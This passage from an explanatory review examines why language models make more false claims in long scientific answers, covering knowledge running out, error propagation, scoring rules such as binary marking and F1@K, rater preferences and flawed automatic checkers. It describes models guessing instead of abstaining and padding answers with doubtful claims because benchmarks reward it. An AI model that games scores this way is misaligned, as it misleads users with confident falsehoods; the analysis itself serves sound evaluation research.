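GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and about 11% or 12% with reasoning. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro show where rarity matters. The first row gives the share of all facts it had encoded, and the second gives the share of encoded facts it could recall without reasoning.

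| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from popular pages | Facts from little-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones, which narrowed the gap without closing it. On this evidence, "running out" is often misleading, since the model has the fact but can't reliably produce it. The encoding test also shows that the right preceding text can bring out a fact that a bare question does not. Accurate early paragraphs might therefore help a model recall later details, which complicates the idea that long answers must deteriorate. Calderon and colleagues used only short questions, so they did not test the effect of length or position. They also note that their facts are relatively prominent, which suggests that the details of specialist papers may be less well encoded.

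For science, the closest evidence comes from bibliographic details. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's references to computer science papers were more accurate for highly cited works, and almost word for word for those with more than about 1,000 citations. The prompt did not give the model the option to answer "I don't know". *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers. Only 40% to 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. This could equally mean that the model favored famous works or that it generated references to all sorts of works and got only the famous ones right.

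Models still make many citation errors when they can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers in four scientific fields and asked for a complete reference to each. The models got 83.6% of the reference fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rarity is not the only reason for this gap, because most of the recent papers appeared after the models' training data ended and search engines may not have indexed them fully. GPT-5 scored 59.7% on artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 34.6% on those from 2026, though it had trained on neither group. The experiment tested single references and did not vary the length of an answer.

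A model may guess instead of stopping when its reliable knowledge runs out, and an experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests why. They asked short questions about real but obscure items, such as paintings in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about items they had made up. Models declined more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was real. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves enough to prompt a guess. Many of the further details in a long scientific answer are probably like the obscure items, with some trace in the training data but too little to support a reliable answer.

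### What each view predicts

If either view is right, the end of an answer should be less accurate than its beginning, and Min and colleagues found this for all three systems they tested in 2023. They suggested both that early sentences contain widely repeated facts, such as a person's nationality and profession, and that errors in early sentences may lead to errors in later ones. They measured the position of claims but did not vary the length of the answers, and the fall in precision alone could not distinguish between the two explanations.

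The annotations contain limited evidence that mistakes spread. Annotators marked some claims as irrelevant, and for ChatGPT nearly all of these depended on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, a sentence about a film's director is irrelevant in a biography if the person never appeared in the film. Such claims made up roughly a quarter of all those that failed the check, so most failures were of other kinds.

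The two views can be written as one formula. Let r_i be the basic chance that claim i is false, and let d be the extra risk once the answer contains a mistake:

chance that claim i is false = r_i + d × (chance of an earlier mistake)

In pure exhaustion, r_i rises through the answer and d is zero, while in pure propagation, r_i stays constant and d is positive. Suppose r_i is 2% and any earlier mistake raises the risk to 10%, so that d is 8 percentage points. The average error rate then rises from 2% at the first claim to 4.5% at the twentieth and 7% at the fiftieth, only because more answers contain a mistake by then. A graph of accuracy against position would therefore look much like one produced by exhaustion.

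To separate them, a researcher has to intervene in the answer or look more closely at which claims fail.

| Test | If mistakes spread | If knowledge runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an early error and let the model continue | Later claims improve | Later claims hardly change |
| Insert a false sentence near the start | Later claims get worse | Later claims hardly change |
| Change the subject partway through | Errors may continue | Accuracy recovers |
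| Look only at answers with no mistakes so far | Error rate stays level | Error rate still rises |
| Ask about a false later claim separately | The model often rejects it | The model often repeats it |

Changing the subject tests exhaustion more cleanly than propagation. If self-conditioning causes the later errors, earlier mistakes should still do harm after the change, but if a false premise causes them, accuracy should recover because a paragraph on a new subject no longer depends on that premise. A recovery would therefore be consistent with exhaustion but would not rule out errors like the BVI one. The new subject must also be as well documented as the old one, or the comparison would only measure which subject the model knows better.

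Looking only at answers without mistakes has a different weakness, because those answers are more likely to be about subjects on which the model has reliable knowledge. Runs of consecutive errors, such as those Islam and colleagues report, are also ambiguous, because one mistake may have led to the next or the answer may have reached a part of the subject on which the model has little reliable knowledge.

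Mistakes can spread and reliable knowledge can run out in the same answer. A model writing about a drug may run out of well-known trials, guess the dose in an obscure one and then calculate a daily total from the guess. Correcting the dose would fix the total, but it would not help the model with the next obscure trial.

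## The view that training and scoring reward saying more

Facts exhaustion requires a model to keep writing after its reliable knowledge has run out. The model could instead stop early or leave out details it is unsure of. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and developers build models to do well on tests. The argument is about questions with one answer, so it needs some adaptation before it applies to a page of claims.

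### Why guessing pays on short questions

The argument begins with pretraining, the first of two stages of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even when the text contains none. A model that wrote only valid statements could also tell valid statements from invalid ones, so writing them is at least as hard as telling them apart. Roughly, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid.

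Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. A person's name gives no hint of their birthday, so a model that has seen the date at most once has little basis for choosing it over the other 364. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result gives a mathematical reason for poor accuracy on rarely documented facts. Hallucination still isn't inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a fixed list, does sums with a calculator and answers everything else with "I don't know".

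The second stage, post-training, turns a model that imitates text into an assistant and could teach it to decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues think that binary marking discourages this. It gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so even an unlikely guess has a better expected score than declining. A random guess at a birthday, for example, is right one time in 365. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

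Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 questions on a test of 100. The first declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses at them and gets 10 right. The second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, although the second has made 30 false statements and the first has made none.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers to real users' tasks on a scale of one to ten, which makes it the closest of the ten to everyday long answers. Under its rubric, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations. Language models grade answers in four of the ten benchmarks, so a wrong but convincing answer may sometimes be marked correct. On this view, adding a few hallucination tests won't change much while the main leaderboards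 still reward guessing.

### The threshold for answering

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has probability c of being right, giving it earns on average:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t), which is positive, gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining, which scores zero, exactly when c is greater than t.

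Binary marking is the case t = 0, in which every guess is worth making. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, apparently by mistake. With a one-point penalty, the cautious model in the example keeps its 60 points and the guesser falls to 40. The guesser is right on a quarter of its extra answers, so the two would tie at t = 0.25, where the penalty is a third of a point.

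The rule helps only if the model can judge its own confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time when it believes it is 95% sure will answer despite a nine-point penalty for errors, and will lose three points per question on average. Vempala (2025), a co-author of the paper, argued in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training damages this ability because it treats "I don't know" as no better than an error. The paper reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning.

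### A long answer has no single point at which to abstain

Kalai and colleagues suggest fitting open-ended answers into their framework by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, although they add that degrees of error would be more natural. Taken literally, the threshold rule would then make even good models refuse to write long answers. A model whose claims each have an independent 2% chance of being false would have to refuse any answer of 35 or more claims at t = 0.5, and any answer of more than five claims at t = 0.9.

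Applying the rule to each claim works better in theory. If every supported claim earns a point and every false one loses t/(1 − t) points, the model maximizes its expected total by including only claims whose probability of being true is above t. But a short question determines which claim is scored, whereas a model writing a long answer chooses its own claims. "The Sun is a star" would earn as much as the fourth-power law. A model could keep adding points by including safe trivia or splitting one fact into three sentences.

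Claims also depend on each other. In the invented answer about the sky, the sentence on violet light is partly false, but it helps explain why the sky isn't violet. Omitting it would make the answer more accurate but remove half of the explanation. The model can also make a vaguer claim. It might assign a probability near 1 to the true claim that Rayleigh credited air molecules in the late nineteenth century, but a lower probability to the year 1871. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories, right, wrong and "I don't know", leave out other ways to signal uncertainty, such as hedging, omitting details and asking questions.

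Readers seldom notice this kind of caution. They can see a refusal, and may be annoyed by it or grateful for it, but someone reading a review of a drug can't tell that the model left out a dose because it was unsure. The model therefore gets no credit for the omission, and its review may look less complete than another model's. Tests by Bang and colleagues suggested that models use outright refusal mainly for narrow questions.

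### What F1@K rewards

F1@K, the usual score for long answers, creates an incentive of its own. For an answer with N claims, of which S are supported, the score takes a simpler form as long as S is below the target K:

F1@K = 2S/(N + K)

Adding one more claim always raises N by one, and it raises S by one with probability p. The expected score becomes 2(S + p)/(N + K + 1). This is higher than before if:

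p > S/(N + K)

The right-hand side is half the current score. Since the score can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed one half. Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a claim that is as likely to be false as true never lowers the expected score and nearly always raises it.

Suppose K is 40 and an answer contains 20 claims, 19 of them supported. It scores 38/60, or 0.63, so adding another claim raises the expected score if that claim has more than a 32% chance of being right. If the model adds 20 claims that are each right half the time, the expected number of supported claims is 29 out of 40, and the expected score rises to 58/80, or 0.725. But precision falls from 95% to 72.5%, and the expected number of unsupported claims rises from 1 to 11.

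A higher K lowers the threshold further. The table shows the threshold for the same answer, with 19 of its 20 claims supported.

| K | Score | Chance of being right above which another claim pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 48% |
| 32 | 0.73 | 37% |
| 40 | 0.63 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 16% |

HalluLens uses the second of these values and *FactAlign* uses the last. At that last value, adding a claim that is five times as likely to be wrong as right still raises the expected score. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the median as K, so about half of all answers fall below the target. If models became wordier and researchers recalculated the median, the target would rise too.

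The incentive changes abruptly once S reaches K. Recall is then already 1, so another claim raises the score only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim in the answer. For an answer with 95% precision, the probability of being right that a claim needs to raise the score jumps from below 50% to about 95%. The metric therefore gives a strong incentive to reach K, even by adding doubtful claims, and little incentive to go beyond it.

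Scoring on precision alone sets the strict threshold from the start. If 19 of 20 claims are supported, a 21st must be more than 95% likely to be supported to raise the expected precision, and the best policy is to state the single surest fact and stop. Fan and colleagues' hallucination rate works this way. It is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number they could extract and verify, and they extract only claims that come with a reference. A model could therefore lower its rate by writing less or by attaching citations only to its safest claims. The high rates they found can't be a response to their own scoring, which doesn't reward saying more.

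A penalty for each false claim falls between these extremes. If each false claim subtracts nine points, the 20-claim answer scores 10, and the 40-claim answer has an expected score of −70.

The scoring rule also determines how far a model goes into the less certain parts of its knowledge. In the earlier example, the model has forty facts and gets the last twenty right only 85% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, it would stop after the first twenty. To maximize F1@K with K at 40, it would state all forty and then add guesses that are right half the time until it had 40 supported claims. Incentives and facts exhaustion would then both be part of the same explanation.

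Something similar seems to happen in political persuasion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the explanation that a speaker who needs a million facts will run out of good ones and include worse ones "to fill your fact quota". The chatbots studied were trying to change people's views of candidates, not answer scientific questions, but a demand for many facts could have the same effect on scientific answers.

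The derivation shows what a model would learn if a developer trained it to maximize F1@K, but not whether developers of commercial chatbots do this. Their models' long answers may owe more to what raters like.

### Raters and fluent answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people, or sometimes another language model, compare alternative answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters prefer full and confident answers even when they are partly wrong, the model being trained learns to write them.

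Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a 2026 study by the university's communication scientists, in which users rated an eloquent chatbot with incorrect information as highly as a curt one with correct answers. Because the chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, the equal ratings suggest that eloquence made up for the errors. Eloquent answers may also be longer, and the ratings don't show how much of the effect came from length. The subject was a novel, and users might be stricter about medicine or physics.

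An older Purdue University study examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found misinformation in 52% of them. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that the answers were wordier than those of human programmers, and that people tended to trust them because they were polite and well written. This again connects trust with style but doesn't isolate the effect of length, and current models make far fewer such errors.

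The evidence on confidence is more mixed. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot* describes an experiment with 24 people, who rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the confident chatbot as their main source. But some participants became suspicious when it sounded very confident and couldn't support its claims, and some found "I'm not sure" honest. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, but the results suggest that raters could reward well-placed uncertainty.

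All three studies are about ordinary users, whereas the raters who help train a model may have instructions and time to check its claims. But checking scientific answers takes a long time. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, because they first had to understand the papers. A rater who spends a few minutes on each answer can judge whether it is clear, thorough and well organized, but can't check twelve claims against the literature. People who evaluate chatbots also tend to rely more on surface features as the material gets denser. Ratings therefore probably do less to prevent false claims in science than in subjects where errors are obvious, though none of these studies compared subjects.

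### Fine-tuning on new facts

Post-training can also cause false claims even when it doesn't reward guesses. Much of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example prompts paired with good answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model has never seen. By learning to reproduce them, the model might also learn to state specifics in other answers whether or not it knows them.

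Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it. Fan and colleagues cite similar results from the same year, in which fine-tuning on human-labelled data made models less factual when the data contained unfamiliar material.

In April 2026, researchers compared three possible reasons. The model might lack room for more facts, it might be learning by imitation to state facts it hadn't stored, or the new facts might interfere with similar stored ones. They found that interference was a main cause, and that the model forgot more when new facts overlapped more with stored ones. They reduced the damage with self-distillation, which lets the model learn new facts while keeping its other outputs close to what they were. When the model didn't need to learn new facts, freezing some of its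 parameters during fine-tuning also reduced hallucination without harming its performance on the task.

If interference is the main cause, part of what looks like a tendency to guess is damaged knowledge. A better scoring rule would help only if the model could detect which of its facts were damaged. Science may be especially prone to interference because its literature contains many closely similar facts, such as the doses and effect sizes in successive trials of one drug. The finding concerns similar facts in general, so applying it to science is a conjecture.

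Other kinds of post-training come closer to rewarding guesses. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 warning that reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, can make the model less willing to refuse unanswerable questions. They also cite evidence that larger models hallucinate less than smaller ones when they have to answer but aren't reliably better at refusing when they should.

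### What incentives leave unexplained

The argument explains why an uncertain model guesses, but not why the model should be more uncertain about science or towards the end of a long answer. A model that is 99% sure of every claim it could add will add few errors by saying more. GPT-5's error rate on LongFact prompts was only about 1%, even though its developer faced the same leaderboards as other developers.

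The prompt can add to the pressure to say more. Fan and colleagues ended every question, including the follow-ups, with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations. A model that can state a fact correctly but not its source must then omit the fact, leave out the citation or guess the source. This problem would be common in scientific answers but rare in a casual explanation of why the sky is blue. It may explain some of the difference between the two error rates, but the experiment had no comparison without citations to show how much.

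The link between marking and training is also largely theoretical. The claim that declining is never the best response under binary marking is about an ideal test-taker, and Kalai and colleagues call its proof trivial. Their survey covers how ten benchmarks award points, not how developers use them in training. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model under different marking rules and compare their long answers. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that at least one developer has produced a leading model that usually declines questions it can't answer correctly. But the benchmark's questions are short, so the rate is little evidence of what the model would leave out of a long answer.

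Web search reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. If a search finds the answer, the model doesn't need to guess. If the search fails, binary marking still rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. The search can fail only once on a short question, but a long answer may need dozens of facts from papers that are hard to find.

Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring rules. They would state the confidence threshold in the question itself, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and giving the penalty for a mistake. Several exams for people have used penalties in this way, including Indian university entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. When the threshold is stated, one model can be the best at every level of caution, whereas with an unstated penalty each developer must guess how cautious a model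 should be. Kalai and colleagues would also add the rule to established benchmarks, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, not only to special tests of hallucination.

A similar rule for long answers could give credit for at most K supported claims and subtract a fixed amount for every unsupported one:

score = min(S, K) − (N − S) × t/(1 − t)

Below K, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being right is above t, so coin-flip guesses no longer help when t is 0.5 or higher. Beyond K, more claims can't raise the score, which limits padding. The formula still gives trivial and crucial claims the same weight, and someone has to choose K and t. The same choices arise in training methods that reward factuality.

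Strict penalties also require an accurate checker. Suppose a checker never accepts a false claim but rejects a share f of the true ones. A claim with probability p of being true then passes with probability p(1 − f), and is worth stating only if p(1 − f) exceeds t. At t = 0.9, if the checker rejected more than a tenth of true claims, the model would score best by leaving out even facts it is certain of.

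## The view that much of the gap comes from how long answers are checked

A checker that rejects true claims makes long answers look less accurate than they are. This is rarely a problem for short answers, because a grader only has to compare each one with a reference answer, and SimpleQA's grader is rarely wrong. For a long scientific answer, a program has to split the text into claims, search for evidence on each one and decide whether the evidence is good enough. A sceptic could argue that these steps go wrong so often in science that much of the accuracy gap between short and long answers comes from checking errors.

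Published scores give this view some support. On FActScore's biography task, the checker used by Zhao and colleagues accepted more than 90% of GPT-4o's claims, while *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports a factual precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o mini. The smaller model certainly stores fewer facts, but it is hard to believe that nearly nine in ten of its claims are false. The checker in *Beyond Precision* had a separate label for claims that the evidence contradicts. Its most common verdict for every model was "not supported", which covers any claim that the retrieved text doesn't settle.

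### Splitting the answer into claims

Medical advice often contains conditions, and a program that splits the advice into claims can easily drop them. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence telling a patient that, if certain tests are rare, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore's splitter turned this into three claims, two of which were that the tests are rare and that the tests are uncommon. The original sentence asserted neither, and no medical textbook could confirm them. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds that checkers that treat examples and hypotheticals as claims penalize models unfairly.

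Huang and colleagues ran three claim splitters on the same 300 answers to patients' questions. A language model had produced the answers by rewriting advice from verified doctors on Reddit, with instructions to explain terms and add empathy without changing the recommendations. GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge, and a second model judged them against passages from the medical literature.

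| Splitter | Claims per answer | Judged true by GPT-4o | Judged true against medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 65% |

Since the answers were the same, the differences within each column come from the splitter. Annotators checking the claims from three answers found that only 14 of FActScore's 75 were valid. VeriScore's claims were nearly all valid, but it extracted none from 44 of the 300 answers, so a score may be high partly because the splitter discarded most of the text. The judge mattered as much as the splitter. An open medical model accepted 84% of the FActScore claims, while GPT-4o accepted 32% of them, largely because the medical model also accepted invalid claims. The study did not vary the length of the answers.

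*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." One existing splitter extracts only the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, which a checker may reject if its source includes the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the year and the exclusion in the claim, but this creates a different problem, because a wrong year would fail the whole claim even if the population were right. TriQua scores the main statement and each qualifier separately.

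Liu and colleagues compared these three methods with human scores for 157 biographies. The automatic scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the human scores, but differed from them by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. A checker can therefore be good at ranking answers by accuracy but poor at estimating how many errors each contains. Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are also among the easiest long answers to check.

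When a long answer is split into separate claims for checking, a claim can lose its meaning even if every word is copied correctly. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may reject it after finding that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare. They propose testing for this problem by restoring the missing context and checking the claim again to see whether the verdict changes. In science, the missing context might be a species, a dose or a temperature.

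Metropolitansky and Larson also point out that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting text into claims. "California has implemented a plastic bag ban" contains the claim that California exists. In *Peerify* (2026), three programs extracted 739, 923 and 2,464 claims from the same scientific peer reviews. Such differences change an answer's F1@K score. If the evidence supports 90% of an answer's claims and K is 32, the score is 0.43 when the splitter finds 10 claims and 0.87 when it finds 30 in the same text.

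Splitting a claim into parts can also expose a false detail among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a three-part claim from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with paper abstracts. One part gave the wrong direction for a change in a type of neuron. A model judging the whole claim could miss this error because the evidence supported the other two parts, but it found the error when it judged each part separately.

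The gains from splitting claims into parts depend on retrieval. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved verdicts on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. When all parts came with the same evidence, splitting did not improve verdicts on a set of COVID-19 claims and made them worse on another set. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged but cost two to four times as much.

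### Finding the evidence

The details in a long scientific answer often come from the body of a paper, but many checkers see only its abstract or a search snippet. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, show how much abstracts leave out. They took claims that curators had written, with citations, for a database about *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba used to study how cells move and develop. With a language model's help, they labelled how far each cited paper's abstract supported the claim.

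| What the cited abstract supports | Claim–paper pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim in full detail | 816 | 44% |
| Only the core of the claim | 654 | 35% |
| Too little to support the claim | 387 | 21% |

One claim is that messenger RNA from the gene *pkaC* peaks at 20 hours of development, but the cited abstract describes the work only in general terms. A checker that read only abstracts and required support for every detail would reject more than half of these claims, even though people with specialist knowledge wrote them and cited a source. The claims are single statements, so the study didn't measure answer length or position. But if longer answers contain more such details, they will also contain more true claims that this kind of checker can't confirm.

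The search may also miss the right paper. For a claim about where the protein DymA occurs in the cell, a keyword search ranked the cited paper second. A small language model then moved it to sixtieth place and ranked first a paper that matched the general terms but not the protein. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that searches on SciFact failed mainly when a claim used a synonym missing from the abstract.

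Wang and colleagues found that searching full papers helped most where the abstracts were insufficient, although those claims remained harder than the rest. But full papers aren't always available. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) obtained the full text of 81% of 412 cited papers and only the abstract of another 18%.

### Judging the evidence

Better searching would not fix every checking error. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces a checker's mistakes back to the step that caused them. The search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims, yet the checker still gave 62 wrong verdicts, 56 of them despite having the complete evidence. In another setting, with a less complete collection of documents, the evidence was absent from the collection for 37 errors, present but not retrieved for 28, and fully retrieved for only 20. Checks of scientific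 claims can fail in both ways, because papers are hard to obtain and hard to interpret.

Judging models also differ in how readily they accept a claim as supported. Sadeghi and colleagues gave several models claims, each with the abstract of the paper it cited. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the dataset labeled as supported by the abstract, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 34% of the claims for which the abstract was insufficient. A long answer would therefore look worse than it is if GPT-5.4 judged it, and might look better than it is if Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. In tests with the 2026 benchmark ReFACT, models also often failed to locate errors in scientific answers.

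The checker may then judge a claim false just because it found no evidence for it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written from a model's stored knowledge, instructs its judge never to call a claim refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. According to the paper, a judge without this rule would inflate the rate of false claims. Many scores have no separate category for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. The checker that Zhao and colleagues built, for example, counts a claim as a factual error if neither Wikipedia nor a web search supports it.

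In the MedScore tests, Huang and colleagues found that the checker rejected true claims mainly because it lacked relevant passages. They also found that it made mistakes in the answer's favour, sometimes accepting a claim that had lost its conditions and become so general that it matched many documents.

### How often checkers agree with people

Zhao and colleagues compared three checkers on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged every claim, and their majority verdict was taken as correct. BAFE, the team's own checker, compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search if the page doesn't support it.

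| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | about 28 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | about 7 minutes |

FActScore's main weakness was that it relied on one Wikipedia page. It rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page it used, on the actor Lanny Flaherty, doesn't say so. SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and short snippets sometimes misled the judge because they lacked context. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more searches don't necessarily find more useful evidence.

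Even the best of the three disagreed with people on more than a tenth of the claims, while the drop in precision that the same team later measured between short and long biographies was about four points. This doesn't invalidate their result, because random mistakes largely cancel out when researchers compare averages over thousands of claims. Mistakes that lean in one direction could distort the comparison, and an agreement rate doesn't reveal them. The rate also depends on the mix of claims. If 92% of the claims in a test were true, a program that accepted every claim would match people's judgments 92% of the time.

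### What false alarms do to an error rate

Let e be the true share of false claims, a the share of true claims that the checker rejects, and m the share of false claims that it misses. The error rate it reports is then:

reported rate = (1 − e)a + e(1 − m)

Suppose that 4% of an answer's claims are false, and that the checker rejects 8% of true claims and misses 30% of false ones. The checker then wrongly rejects 7.7% of all claims and correctly rejects 2.8%, giving a measured error rate of about 10.5%. Nearly three quarters of the claims it rejects are true. It would still agree with a perfect judge on 91% of claims, slightly above BAFE's rate of agreement with people.

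The same checker overstates low error rates and understates high ones.

| True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% |
| 4% | 10.5% |
| 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 39% |

False alarms outnumber missed errors when nearly all the claims are true, but missed errors become more common as the share of false claims rises. The two are equal when e is a/(a + m), which is about 21% here. False alarms could therefore explain away a reported rate of 30% or 50% only if the checker were much less accurate than this one.

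If researchers know how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that in these terms is:

e = (reported rate − a)/(1 − a − m)

When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the estimate of a. If the checker reports an error rate of 10.5%, the corrected rate is 7% when researchers estimate a at 6%, 4% when they estimate it at 8%, and under 1% when they estimate it at 10%. They would need to check many true claims by hand to tell these values of a apart. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented items in product recommendations, a correction based on only a few labels produced error rates below zero.

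### How checking can create an apparent length effect

A checker whose error rates stay the same throughout an answer can't create a fall in accuracy where none exists, and it makes a real fall look smaller. With the error rates above, each extra percentage point of false claims raises the reported rate by only 0.62 points.

If a checker rejects obscure true claims more often than familiar ones, long answers can appear less accurate than short ones even when they are equally accurate. Suppose a short answer contains only familiar facts, half the claims in a long one are obscure, and 4% of each kind are false. If the checker wrongly rejects 8% of the familiar true claims and 16% of the obscure true ones, the measured error rate is 10.5% for the short answer and 14.3% for the long one. This difference is about as large as the length effect that Zhao and colleagues found.

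This possibility is hard to separate from facts exhaustion. Rarely documented facts are harder for a model to get right and for a checker to confirm, so under either explanation later claims in an answer would fail more often. Human reviewers could tell the two apart by checking a sample of rejected claims from the beginning and end of long answers. If the share that turns out to be true rises towards the end, false alarms explain at least some of the fall in measured accuracy.

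Evidence from other tasks suggests that a judging model's error rate can rise along with the hallucination rate it is used to measure. In the work on recommendations, the judging model was wrong 2.3% of the time on a film catalogue, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon, and the measured rate of invented items rose in the same order.

A checker's mistakes can even reverse a comparison if they differ between the groups being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. A judge's quality can be summarized as 1 − a − m, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and only 0.09 on the second's. Fiedler reports a case in which a correction that assumed equal quality for both models gave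 a confident result in favour of the wrong model. By the same logic, researchers who measure a checker's mistakes on short answers can't safely use the result to correct scores for long ones.

### When specialists do the checking

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, found that specialists often miss errors when checking reports in their own fields. They recruited PhD students who had published first-author papers in areas such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they had published on. Three AI research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open project, then wrote long reports on those questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

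The students judged about 40 claims per report, which the researchers had selected for their importance and risk of error. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. To make most of these, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, for example by attaching the wrong citation, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The others were true claims with a narrow scope and a clear source. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full payment depended on passing them.

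Working alone, they got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Then, in three rounds of auditing, they saw an AI system's verdict and evidence for each claim and decided whether to change their own verdict. They did not know how reliable the system was.

| Round | System whose verdicts the students audited | Hidden tests right |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
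| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The first audit suggests that the improvement did not come from simply looking at the same claims again. Students corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden tests, but never when the system was also wrong. They also kept a correct verdict despite a wrong suggestion much more often than they switched to the wrong one (13.3% versus 2.8%).

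The students' score of 60.8%, or 87 right answers, does not show how accurately specialists judge ordinary claims, because 120 of the 143 hidden tests contained planted errors. A person who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students gave 56 wrong answers, of which at most 23 could have been on true claims, so they missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, or 28% to 47%.

This weakens the sceptic's case, because missed errors make long answers look better than they are. Fatigue may add to the problem. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the session went on. People who check a report from top to bottom may therefore miss more of the errors near its end, which could hide a real decline in accuracy.

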